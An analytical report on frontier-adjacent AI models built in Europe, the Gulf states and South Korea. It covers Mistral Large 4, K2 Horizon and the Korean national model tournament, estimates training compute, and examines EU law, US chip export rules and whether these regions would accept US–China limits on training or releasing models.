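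Running K3 takes the memory of 35 H100s just to hold its weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Smaller models need much less. The weights of Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, would fill about a third of one H100's memory at the same precision. Willison (2026) noted in August that this model scored 52 on the index, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of three models that OpenAI had launched the month before.

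For most outsiders, then, the best model they can use is much better than the best one they could train.

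## What does Europe build, and would it accept limits set by two other powers?

Europe's leading developer of large language models is Mistral, which three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in April 2023. The company opened a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on October 6, 2026, and published the weights on October 29. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview ranked as the best model from outside the United States and China, which makes it the clearest evidence so far of what a third country can build.

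### Mistral Large 4

Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them to process each token. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that the model contains 128 smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through four of them plus one that all tokens share. With this design, called a mixture of experts, a model needs much less computation to train and run than its total size suggests.

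Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centers. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, described the hardware as a 10-megawatt cluster in France (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). That is about half a percent of the 2 gigawatts of AI data center capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts for the continent by the end of 2026. The chips are American, but now that they are installed, it would be hard for anyone to take them back.

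Before releasing the weights, Mistral let cybersecurity companies, other vetted partners and state authorities test a version with weaker moderation and stronger hacking abilities. Mistral quotes one outside tester, the American consulting firm Booz Allen, but describes the early testers who asked for changes to the preview only as governments and enterprises, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). During the three weeks of testing, Mistral kept training the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. The model's score on one coding test rose from 28% to 41%. Unless the testers received the updates, they examined a weaker model than the one Mistral published.

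After the preview, Mistral noticed that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and promised to tighten the safeguards over the following months. Anyone who runs the published weights gets such improvements only by downloading a new version (Cornelißen 2026, *Mistral Large 4*), and an attacker has no reason to do so.

The license lets anyone use, change, retrain and redistribute the model, including commercially, but a company needs a separate license from Mistral to sell access to the model as a service in which customers largely control the inputs. This requirement applies regardless of revenue, according to Cornelißen, whereas Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement only from corporate groups with more than $20 million in revenue. Mistral released the previous model in the series, Large 3, under the Apache 2.0 license, which has no such requirement.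 The new terms protect Mistral's hosting business but do not keep the weights from dangerous users.

### How good the model is

The company that runs a test matters here, because Mistral's announcements mix outside results with its own.

| Test | Who ran it | Large 4 | Best Chinese model with published weights | A leading closed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Index, version 5 (broad ability) | Artificial Analysis | 26 | 32 (GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 59 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
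| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | Artificial Analysis, as reported by Mistral | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 61% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (code quality) | Cognition, as reported by Mistral | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 46% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

At the end of October, Large 4 matched the best downloadable Chinese models at coding but trailed them in broad ability. It was far behind the best closed models on every measure in the table. Its parity in coding could soon end, because Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67% on Terminal-Bench, by November 4.

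The broad score depends on the version of the index. On the previous version, the preview scored 38, 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. On October 27, Artificial Analysis replaced that version with one in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Developers may have tuned the open models to tests whose questions were public, or the new tests may be harder in ways that lower weaker models' scores more.

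Up to April, the frontier moved at 25 points a year on an older scale. At that rate, the old gap is a lag of about ten months and the new one about sixteen, but neither conversion is reliable because the scales differ. Large 4 is near the edge of what counts as frontier-adjacent, and quite possibly past it. The change also casts doubt on short lags measured for Chinese open models, since the gap between the best closed model and the best published weights went from 12 points to 26.

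Large 4 is relatively strong at hacking. Mistral reports a score of 51% on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds, reproduces and fixes security flaws. Two Chinese open models scored 56% and 57%. On one part of the index, the Large 4 preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, but this partly reflects willingness rather than skill, because Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused to do the task and scored near zero.

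Mistral also found that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models it tested. This is reassuring about people who use the model unmodified, but, as Maier observes, it is no evidence about people who fine-tune the refusals away.

### How much compute the training took

Mistral has not published the training compute. Two rough methods give overlapping answers.

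The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed they achieved, and the time. Mistral gives 3,800 GPUs. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’*, gives 4,000, and adds that training took roughly two months, or about 5.2 million seconds. Nvidia's specifications put the peak speed of such a GPU at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The fraction achieved, known as utilization, is an assumption. Large training runs often manage 30% to 40%, and DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model, another mixture of experts, imply about 35%. At 30%:

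3,800 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.3 × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Deutscher (2026), in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, writes that each of the 3,800 chips combines two GPUs, which would double the GPU count, but the site's power supply suggests there are only 3,800 GPUs. Nvidia's racks of 72 such GPUs draw roughly 120 to 130 kilowatts, so 3,800 GPUs need 6 or 7 megawatts before cooling. A 10-megawatt site could supply that, but not twice as much.

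The other method uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the 49 billion active parameters. Here the unknown is the number of training tokens. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which predates Large 4, found that Mistral gives no information about its training data. DeepSeek and Moonshot reported about 15 trillion tokens for V3 and Kimi K2, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, so 15 to 40 trillion is a reasonable range. At 30 trillion:

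6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Method | Assumed inputs | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware, 16-bit arithmetic | 20–40% utilization for 60 days | 1.0–2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 8-bit arithmetic (twice the peak speed) | 20–40% utilization for 60 days | 2.0–3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware, 16-bit, only half the time spent on the main training run | 20–40% utilization for 30 days | 0.5–1.0 × 10²⁵ |
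| Parameters and tokens | 15–40 trillion tokens | 0.4–1.2 × 10²⁵ |

The middle hardware estimate would imply about 50 trillion tokens, more than those Chinese developers reported. The chips probably did less arithmetic than the formula assumes, and reinforcement learning may be part of the reason. According to Deutscher, the model produced 33 billion tokens a day during reinforcement learning, and Mistral trained on just under half of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the daily total is about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 3% of what the cluster would do in a day of ordinary training at 30% utilization. If the two months included several weeks of reinforcement learning, the hardware method greatly overestimates the compute used.

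Based on all the methods together, the most plausible range seems to be 0.5 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's main legal threshold for powerful models is 10²⁵ FLOP, in the middle of that range.

### Public and academic models

A Swiss public project has come close to that scale. In September 2025, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within the plausible range for Large 4. The team published its data and training methods as well as the weights. But in the team's own tests, Apertus performed about as well as Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1. Compute alone doesn't explain Mistral's better results. Skilled staff, later methods and reinforcement learning probably account for much of the difference, and export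 controls can't easily withhold them.

EuroLLM, from a group of European universities and companies, is much smaller. Its 22-billion-parameter model was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and was meant to cover every official EU language rather than to compete at the frontier. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 organizations, began a three-year project in February 2025 with a budget of €37 million. That budget has to fund a family of open models, so OpenEuroLLM is unlikely to catch up with the leading developers, though it will train people who might later help to do so.

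Germany's best-known AI developer, Aleph Alpha, moved away from competing on large general models in 2024 and later agreed to combine with Cohere of Canada. Both sell AI to governments and companies that want an alternative to the large American developers. The merger would pool customers and engineers from two third countries but leave Europe with fewer independent developers. If the United States and China wanted Europe's cooperation on frontier-scale general models, they would mostly need Mistral to cooperate.

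### What EU law already requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. It covers anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese developers. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation for regulators that includes the training compute, and give information to companies that build on the model.

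Open-weight developers don't have to meet those last two duties if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source license. Two things end the exemption:

- A model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that it has the capabilities for this if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a total that includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line.
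- The license is too restrictive. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a requirement to buy a separate license for particular commercial uses as disqualifying.

Judging by its terms, Large 4 probably fails the license test, because hosting companies need Mistral's permission. If it does fail, Mistral owes regulators the full documentation however much compute it used, and the Commission could ask the company for the actual figure to check the estimate above.

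Crossing the compute line matters more, because the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It may argue that its model is not dangerous despite the compute. Nothing in the Act requires approval before release, so Mistral could publish a model before making that argument. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall order would not remove the copies of Large 4 that people have already downloaded.

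The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It left the duties for general-purpose models and the 10²⁵ threshold in place.

### What Europeans have said

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told CNBC that the company would not slow down and described the American safety debate as a cover for rivals' negligence (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). A month later, he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI. The chief executive of DeepL, a German translation company, agreed, saying "We need our own models" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Both companies have a commercial interest in that view.

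Their customers worry instead about losing access to models. When the US government's June order forced Anthropic to suspend two models, its customers lost access to them for nearly three weeks. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" is now the top request from clients in finance, manufacturing and healthcare, and that nobody can cut off a model whose weights are public. He also said that Beijing might put export controls on Chinese models. Such controls would mostly affect future versions.

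European governments have funded independent AI supply. In February 2025, the Commission launched a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centers. The Europe 2031 forecast argues that owning a meaningful share of the world's compute would make foreign powers hesitate to cut Europe off. But it puts Europe's share at about 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025, and projects a brief rise to 8% in 2028 before it falls back.

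Governments have also tried to protect their developers from European rules. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The final Act imposed binding duties anyway, though they were milder for open models. Mensch later joined dozens of other executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act.

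European governments do support shared safety rules, at least when they help to write them. The EU passed the AI Act, and Mistral signed the voluntary code of practice that goes with it. The EU and Britain signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024, and France led the Paris Call.

### Which limits Europe might accept

No European government has had to say whether it would follow a US–China deal with real limits, so what follows is inference from the record above.

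Limits on how AI is used look easiest for Europe to accept. France and Britain have their own nuclear weapons, and in 2022 they joined the United States in promising to keep humans in control of decisions to use them. If the US and China made a similar promise, France and Britain could accept it without committing to anything new.

Whether Europe would accept a limit on training depends almost entirely on where the limit is set. Mistral could accept a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP and carry on, since its present cluster would need about 13 months to reach that total at the pace of the middle estimate. A ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would stop it from training a successor to Large 4 at the same scale or larger, while American and Chinese companies kept whatever lead they had when the limits began. European governments would have good reason to see the lower ceiling as a cartel, even if the two powers meant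 it as a safety measure.

Europe would be least likely to accept limits on releasing weights. Mistral's business depends on publishing models, and European companies want models they can keep using whatever Washington and Beijing decide. A deal would also make Europe's answer matter more. When Mistral published Large 4, people could already download stronger Chinese models, so the release gave dangerous users little they couldn't already get, except perhaps in a few coding and security tasks. If Chinese developers stopped publishing under a deal, Mistral's next model could be the most capable new model available for download.

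Europe would be more likely to agree to limits if the two powers included it in the negotiations than if they presented finished terms. The EU could make a limit law across 27 countries. The Commission can already change the compute threshold, and it negotiated the Council of Europe treaty on the EU's behalf. Real limits on release would still need new legislation, and France or Germany could organize opposition to it. Member states keep control of national security matters, and Britain, Switzerland and Norway would each decide separately.

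## How independent are the Gulf states' open models?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) can train a large model without starting from another developer's weights, and it published one such model in September 2026. But it can't make the chips it needs for training. Almost all of the Gulf's advanced AI chips are American designs, and the US government decides who in the region may receive them. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar therefore have more freedom over what they publish than over how far they can expand their AI development.

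### K2 Horizon

The strongest Gulf model is probably K2 Horizon, which has no connection to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, developed it and released six sizes on September 3. The smallest, for watches and sensors, has 0.9 billion parameters. The largest is a mixture of experts with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, checked each model's license and found that all six use Apache 2.0, which permits any use, including commercial hosting.

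The institute's founder, Eric Xing, promised to release the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) along with the weights, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). The day after the launch, Cornelißen found that the main datasets were locked and the largest model's checkpoints were promised but not yet released. By November, *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026), the technical report, described all of it as available. This matters for a deal on releases because a group with the data, code and checkpoints can resume the training or repeat it with changes, whereas someone who downloads Mistral Large 4 gets only the finished model.

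Four of the six models share a training text of 22 trillion tokens. If the largest is one of them, the usual rule gives:

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is well below the plausible range for Mistral Large 4 and about half of what the Swiss used for Apertus. It is even slightly less than the 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B in 2023.

Artificial Analysis gave the largest K2 Horizon model 47 on its Intelligence Index, 30 points more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). If the scale was the same as in August, it trailed Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored 52 with about a fourteenth as many parameters.

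K2 Horizon was also about 13 points behind July's leader. That is a lag of roughly six months at a rate of 25 points a year, which was measured on an older scale. But in the October ranking, Mistral's preview scored 38 points, ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China. If that ranking included K2 Horizon, it scored below 38, and its lag was more like ten months or longer. K2 Horizon is frontier-adjacent by the first estimate and borderline by the second.

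### Where the Gulf models came from

MBZUAI has sometimes built on other developers' models. In September 2025, it and the Abu Dhabi company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Three months later, the university published its own 70-billion-parameter model and began building on that instead.

K2 Horizon may still have depended on foreign models for some of its training data. Its developers used one or more models to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for its training. If any of these were American or Chinese, the university was distilling them, even though it copied no weights.

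| Model | Maker | Largest size | License | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K2 Horizon (2026) | MBZUAI | 375 billion | Apache 2.0 | Trained from the start |
| K2 Think (2025) | MBZUAI and G42 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 |
| Falcon H1 (2025) | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 34 billion | Its own, based on Apache 2.0 with a use policy | Trained from the start |
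| Jais 2 (2025) | G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras (US) | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | Trained from the start |
| ALLaM 7B (2025) | Saudi Data and AI Authority, now HUMAIN | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 | Trained from the start |

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center, became known for Falcon 180B, the largest open-weight model of its day. It has since turned to small models. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* describes Falcon as a family for smaller devices and regional uses, and the institute's October 2026 releases fit that description. They include Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model designed for the Emirati dialect (Al-Ittihad, *الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية*, 2026), and a speech recognition model described in *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026). A model for a single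 dialect is more likely to be adapted from an existing Falcon model than trained from scratch, but either way the base would be Emirati.

G42 and the Saudis have mixed the two approaches. An earlier 70-billion-parameter Jais was built on Meta's Llama 2, as were the larger early versions of ALLaM, the Saudi Arabic model. HUMAIN, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025, took over ALLaM and used a 34-billion-parameter version to run its own chat app that August. The published 7-billion-parameter version of ALLaM is too small to matter much to a deal about dangerous capabilities.

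Rankings of "sovereign AI" can give a more flattering picture. The research firm Counterpoint named the Middle East the most mature region in the first half of 2026 and put the UAE first on the strength of Falcon H1, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*. The index concerns how far countries build and control their own models, not how capable those models are. K2 Horizon, by contrast, is the region's most capable model, but Cornelißen notes that its documentation lists English for every size, adds Chinese for the smallest, and lists Arabic for none.

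The early models also depended on American computers. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud, and G42 trained the first Jais models on Cerebras machines in California.

### How the chips arrive

Since 2023, exporters have generally needed a license from the US Commerce Department to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf. In May 2025, during Trump's visit to the region, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for much larger sales. The UAE promised to prevent the chips from being diverted and to fund American data centers at least as large as its own. They also announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is building a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE with Nvidia and other US companies. Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with Washington that November. Hours after an investment forum in Washington, the Commerce Department authorized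 the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and HUMAIN (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*).

For the UAE, a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 replaced much of the case-by-case licensing with a list. The text is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). An exporter now works through roughly these steps:

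1. Check who will receive and use the chips. UAE government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight US companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, need no license.
2. If anyone else is a final recipient or user, apply for a license. A company may also ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.
3. Check what the chips are for. Even a listed company needs a license if the exporter knows the chips will train models for Chinese-headquartered firms for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains.
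4. Check whether the data center serves Chinese customers. Since November 19, exporters anywhere need a license to supply one that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of a performance measure, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so a Gulf data center reaches the threshold when it rents Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Critics had worried about this kind of renting when the July rule appeared, according to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026).

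The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless they become US companies or successfully apply to keep it. The government exemption doesn't cover state-owned corporations or organizations that work for the government under contracts or grants. MBZUAI isn't on the exemption list, so it may have to rely on access granted by those that are, although renting computing time from G42 or an American cloud company is usually simpler than importing chips.

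Saudi Arabia and Qatar have no such list and still depend on licenses. Qatar reached its own agreement in November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) values it at tens of billions of dollars. The deal covers 300,000 chips, but up to 200,000 will go into American-owned data centers in Qatar, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026).

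Deliveries lag well behind these announcements. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on December 8 that the developer had finished the first two buildings of the Abu Dhabi campus, which total 200 megawatts. Mistral runs 3,800 GPUs on a 10-megawatt site. At that ratio, 200 megawatts could power about 76,000, though the buildings could be finished without that many chips installed. HUMAIN said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hancock reports that the company's latest plan is for about 27,000, with a first phase starting in the last quarter of 2026 and large deployments only from mid-2027.

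### What the conditions leave out

None of the published conditions stops a Gulf developer from releasing a model. The UAE rule covers who may receive chips and, together with other export rules, what recipients may do with them, but it has no clause about open weights. MBZUAI published K2 Horizon eight weeks after the rule took effect.

An earlier rule came closer to covering open models. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of very large models, but only unpublished ones. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed the classification in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The restriction on training for Chinese military clients doesn't cover open models either, since it applies to work done for a particular customer, and a model on a public website has none.

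The governments have not published their agreements in full, so these could include a private promise about model releases. If G42 becomes a US company, the US government could also give it direct orders, as it did to Anthropic in June.

### Between Washington and Beijing

The Gulf states have bought influence in the American AI industry. Abu Dhabi's investment firm MGX holds stakes in OpenAI and in its Stargate data center project in the United States, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. The Commerce Department says it will look favorably on chip licenses for MGX, which is not on the UAE list. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency linked to the Trump family to make a $2 billion investment. This makes it harder to tell how much of the UAE's access to chips comes from security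 policy and how much from money.

G42 once worked with Huawei and held shares in ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Under American pressure, it sold its Chinese holdings and agreed to remove Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese ties. Huawei and Alibaba both offer cloud services there, and a venture fund owned by Aramco, the state oil company, invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024.

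The Gulf states have kept using Chinese models after dropping Chinese suppliers. K2 Think, which builds on a Chinese model, came out more than a year after Microsoft's investment, and Aramco has run DeepSeek's model in its own data center. Because the Gulf states can download these models, they can use Chinese AI without buying Chinese hardware, and so avoid the dependence that worries Washington most. The politics could still change. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that Israel, the UAE and Qatar all deepened their AI cooperation with Washington in November 2026, as part of an American effort to blunt China's edge.

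### The war with Iran

The 2026 war showed that data centers in the Gulf are within range of Iranian weapons. Amazon reported in March that drone strikes had damaged its facilities in the UAE and Bahrain. An owner can move model weights to another country in hours, but not a gigawatt of chips and cooling equipment. Concentrating a national AI program on one campus therefore leaves it vulnerable to attack, and export licenses don't reduce that risk.

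The war also improved the UAE's access to chips. The July rule cites the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign, as one reason for better treatment. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* describes the change as a reward.

The war's effect on investment is harder to establish. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that G42 still expected the campus's first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026, and the buildings were ready in early December. The Qatar agreement also came after the war. But these projects had strong political backing, so they provide little evidence of whether private investors went elsewhere. There is good evidence of physical damage and of a diplomatic gain, but not of a lasting loss of money.

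### Does Washington have a veto?

Washington has something like a veto over the Gulf's AI growth. It can refuse licenses, let G42's exemption lapse or take a company off the list. American companies will also own or operate much of the new capacity, including most of Qatar's, and could cut off a tenant. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and HUMAIN deals rest on agreements between governments, which makes them sturdier than an ordinary sales contract but ties them to relations with Washington. Members of Congress want to tighten chip controls further through the annual defense bill.

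The veto is much weaker over models like those the Gulf already publishes. Repeating K2 Horizon's main training run would take about three months on 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The 35,000 GB300s authorized for G42 could do it in about a day and a half at 30% of peak. Refusing the next chip shipment wouldn't prevent such a run or undo a release.

The same 35,000 chips could also reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the higher of the two training ceilings considered for Europe, in a little over six weeks. So a two-party deal that limits training would need rules for Gulf data centers before the chips were installed, or some way to monitor them afterward. That looks achievable where an American company runs the site, but would be harder at a site that G42 or HUMAIN runs for itself.

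To limit open-model releases, Washington would have to add a condition it has never publicly asked for, even though its own policy favors open models. It would also be asking partners whose money and military help it wants. Washington has less leverage once the chips are running than when it approves them. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return for easing its controls on the UAE.

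Still, the Gulf governments would probably accept a release limit sooner than Europe would. Mistral makes part of its money from open models, whereas Abu Dhabi publishes K2 Horizon mainly for prestige and research, and its larger plans depend on hundreds of thousands of chips it doesn't yet have. Washington would have leverage if it were willing to threaten to withhold them. If G42 becomes American by April, a US–China deal would bind it directly, but not MBZUAI or the Technology Innovation Institute, which publish the UAE's best-known models.

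## What are India, South Korea, Japan and other middle powers building?

Many governments now pay for what they call sovereign AI, meaning models that people in their own country can train, change and run without a foreign company's permission. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, written by a co-author of that count, reports that fifty of them are building large language models. The results range from a Korean model that was roughly half a year behind the frontier to adapted copies of American and Chinese models.

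Language is one reason governments fund domestic models. The Korean startup Upstage reports in its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) that foreign models need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as its own for the same Korean text. Because most developers charge by the token, a Korean customer pays more for the same request to a foreign model if the price per token is the same.

Security and industry are also reasons to build models. In September 2026, South Korea chose a group led by the internet company Naver's cloud business to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, describes the country's main model project as a way to spread AI through industry and public services. The last reason is fear of being cut off, which became much easier to explain in June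 2026.

### The June withdrawal

Soon after the US export order against Anthropic's two best models, Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, said calls for AI sovereignty had multiplied. He expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*.

Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for a more expensive approach in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*. They argue that a country is safe only if it trains its own model and runs it on its own chips, because a developer that publishes its weights today may stop tomorrow.

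Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". The same week, he announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration under Pax Silica, an American effort to build a bloc around US-led AI and chip supply chains. Signing it didn't stop countries from also pursuing digital sovereignty. The UAE's assistant foreign minister, who was in Washington for the event, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through trusted partners and that it was too early to judge the order's effect.

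India and Japan started their programs in 2024 and South Korea started its own in 2025, so the June withdrawal can't explain why these programs exist. South Korea announced a much larger program four months after the withdrawal, but officials justified it by citing the rapid progress of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and the threat of cyberattacks. There is good evidence that the withdrawal changed what governments say, but only weak evidence that it changed what they spend.

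### South Korea's tournament

South Korea launched its national foundation-model project in June 2025. The aim was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government set up a tournament instead of choosing one national champion. It lends the teams chips and data, judges them about every six months, eliminates some and gives their resources to the rest.

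Fifteen groups applied, and in August 2025 the South Korean government picked five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, Upstage and NC AI. Kan and colleagues report that the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s for the three teams without enough chips of their own and spent about $45 million on data. They put the project's total budget at about $350 million.

Teams may copy a foreign design, but they must train every component themselves from scratch. According to Kan and colleagues, the government clarified this rule only after the teams had submitted their first models. Naver's model used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen, separate networks that turn images and sound into a form the language model can process. In January 2026, the government eliminated NC AI for scoring lowest and disqualified Naver over the encoders. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and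 could swap them in at any time, but the government refused to readmit it.

That month, the head of another startup, Sionic AI, made the more serious accusation that Upstage had derived its first Solar Open model from one by China's Zhipu. Upstage publicly showed its training records, and the accuser apologized.

The government held an extra contest to fill the gap, and the winner was Motif Technologies, which was a year old and had about 30 developers. All four remaining teams published the weights of new models in the summer of 2026. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives their scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The compute figures below are estimates from the active parameters and training tokens.

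| Model | Team | Parameters (active per token) | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Index score, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 314 billion (13 billion) | 12.5 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 47 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 250 billion (15 billion) | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion (33 billion) | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 35 |
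| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 750 billion (37 billion) | – | – | 31 |

On August 18, the government eliminated Motif, the team with the highest score in the table. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25 (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry said Motif had been weaker on usability.

Motif objected that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the official scoring. This would happen if index scores out of 100 were divided by four to fit a component worth 25 points. The gap between the best and worst teams in the user tests was five points, enough to cancel that lead. Motif also asked whether the users had known which company made which model. It didn't ask to return, and the other three teams went on to the third round. The government plans to choose two finalists in February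 2027.

### How independent and how advanced the Korean models are

The rule about training from scratch covers weights but not data. *Motif 3* (Lim, Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) states that about 70% of the model's training text came from Nemotron, a collection that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia made part of that collection by using Alibaba's Qwen3 to rewrite web pages, so Motif 3 was trained partly on a Chinese model's output even though it contains none of that model's weights.

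SK Telecom also used Nemotron text, along with synthetic data from what its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) calls "stronger open-source models". The company took its method for handling long texts from DeepSeek. About 60% of the text in Upstage's main training mixture was synthetic. The Korean teams can now keep and alter their models whatever foreign companies do, but they built them with a lot of foreign help.

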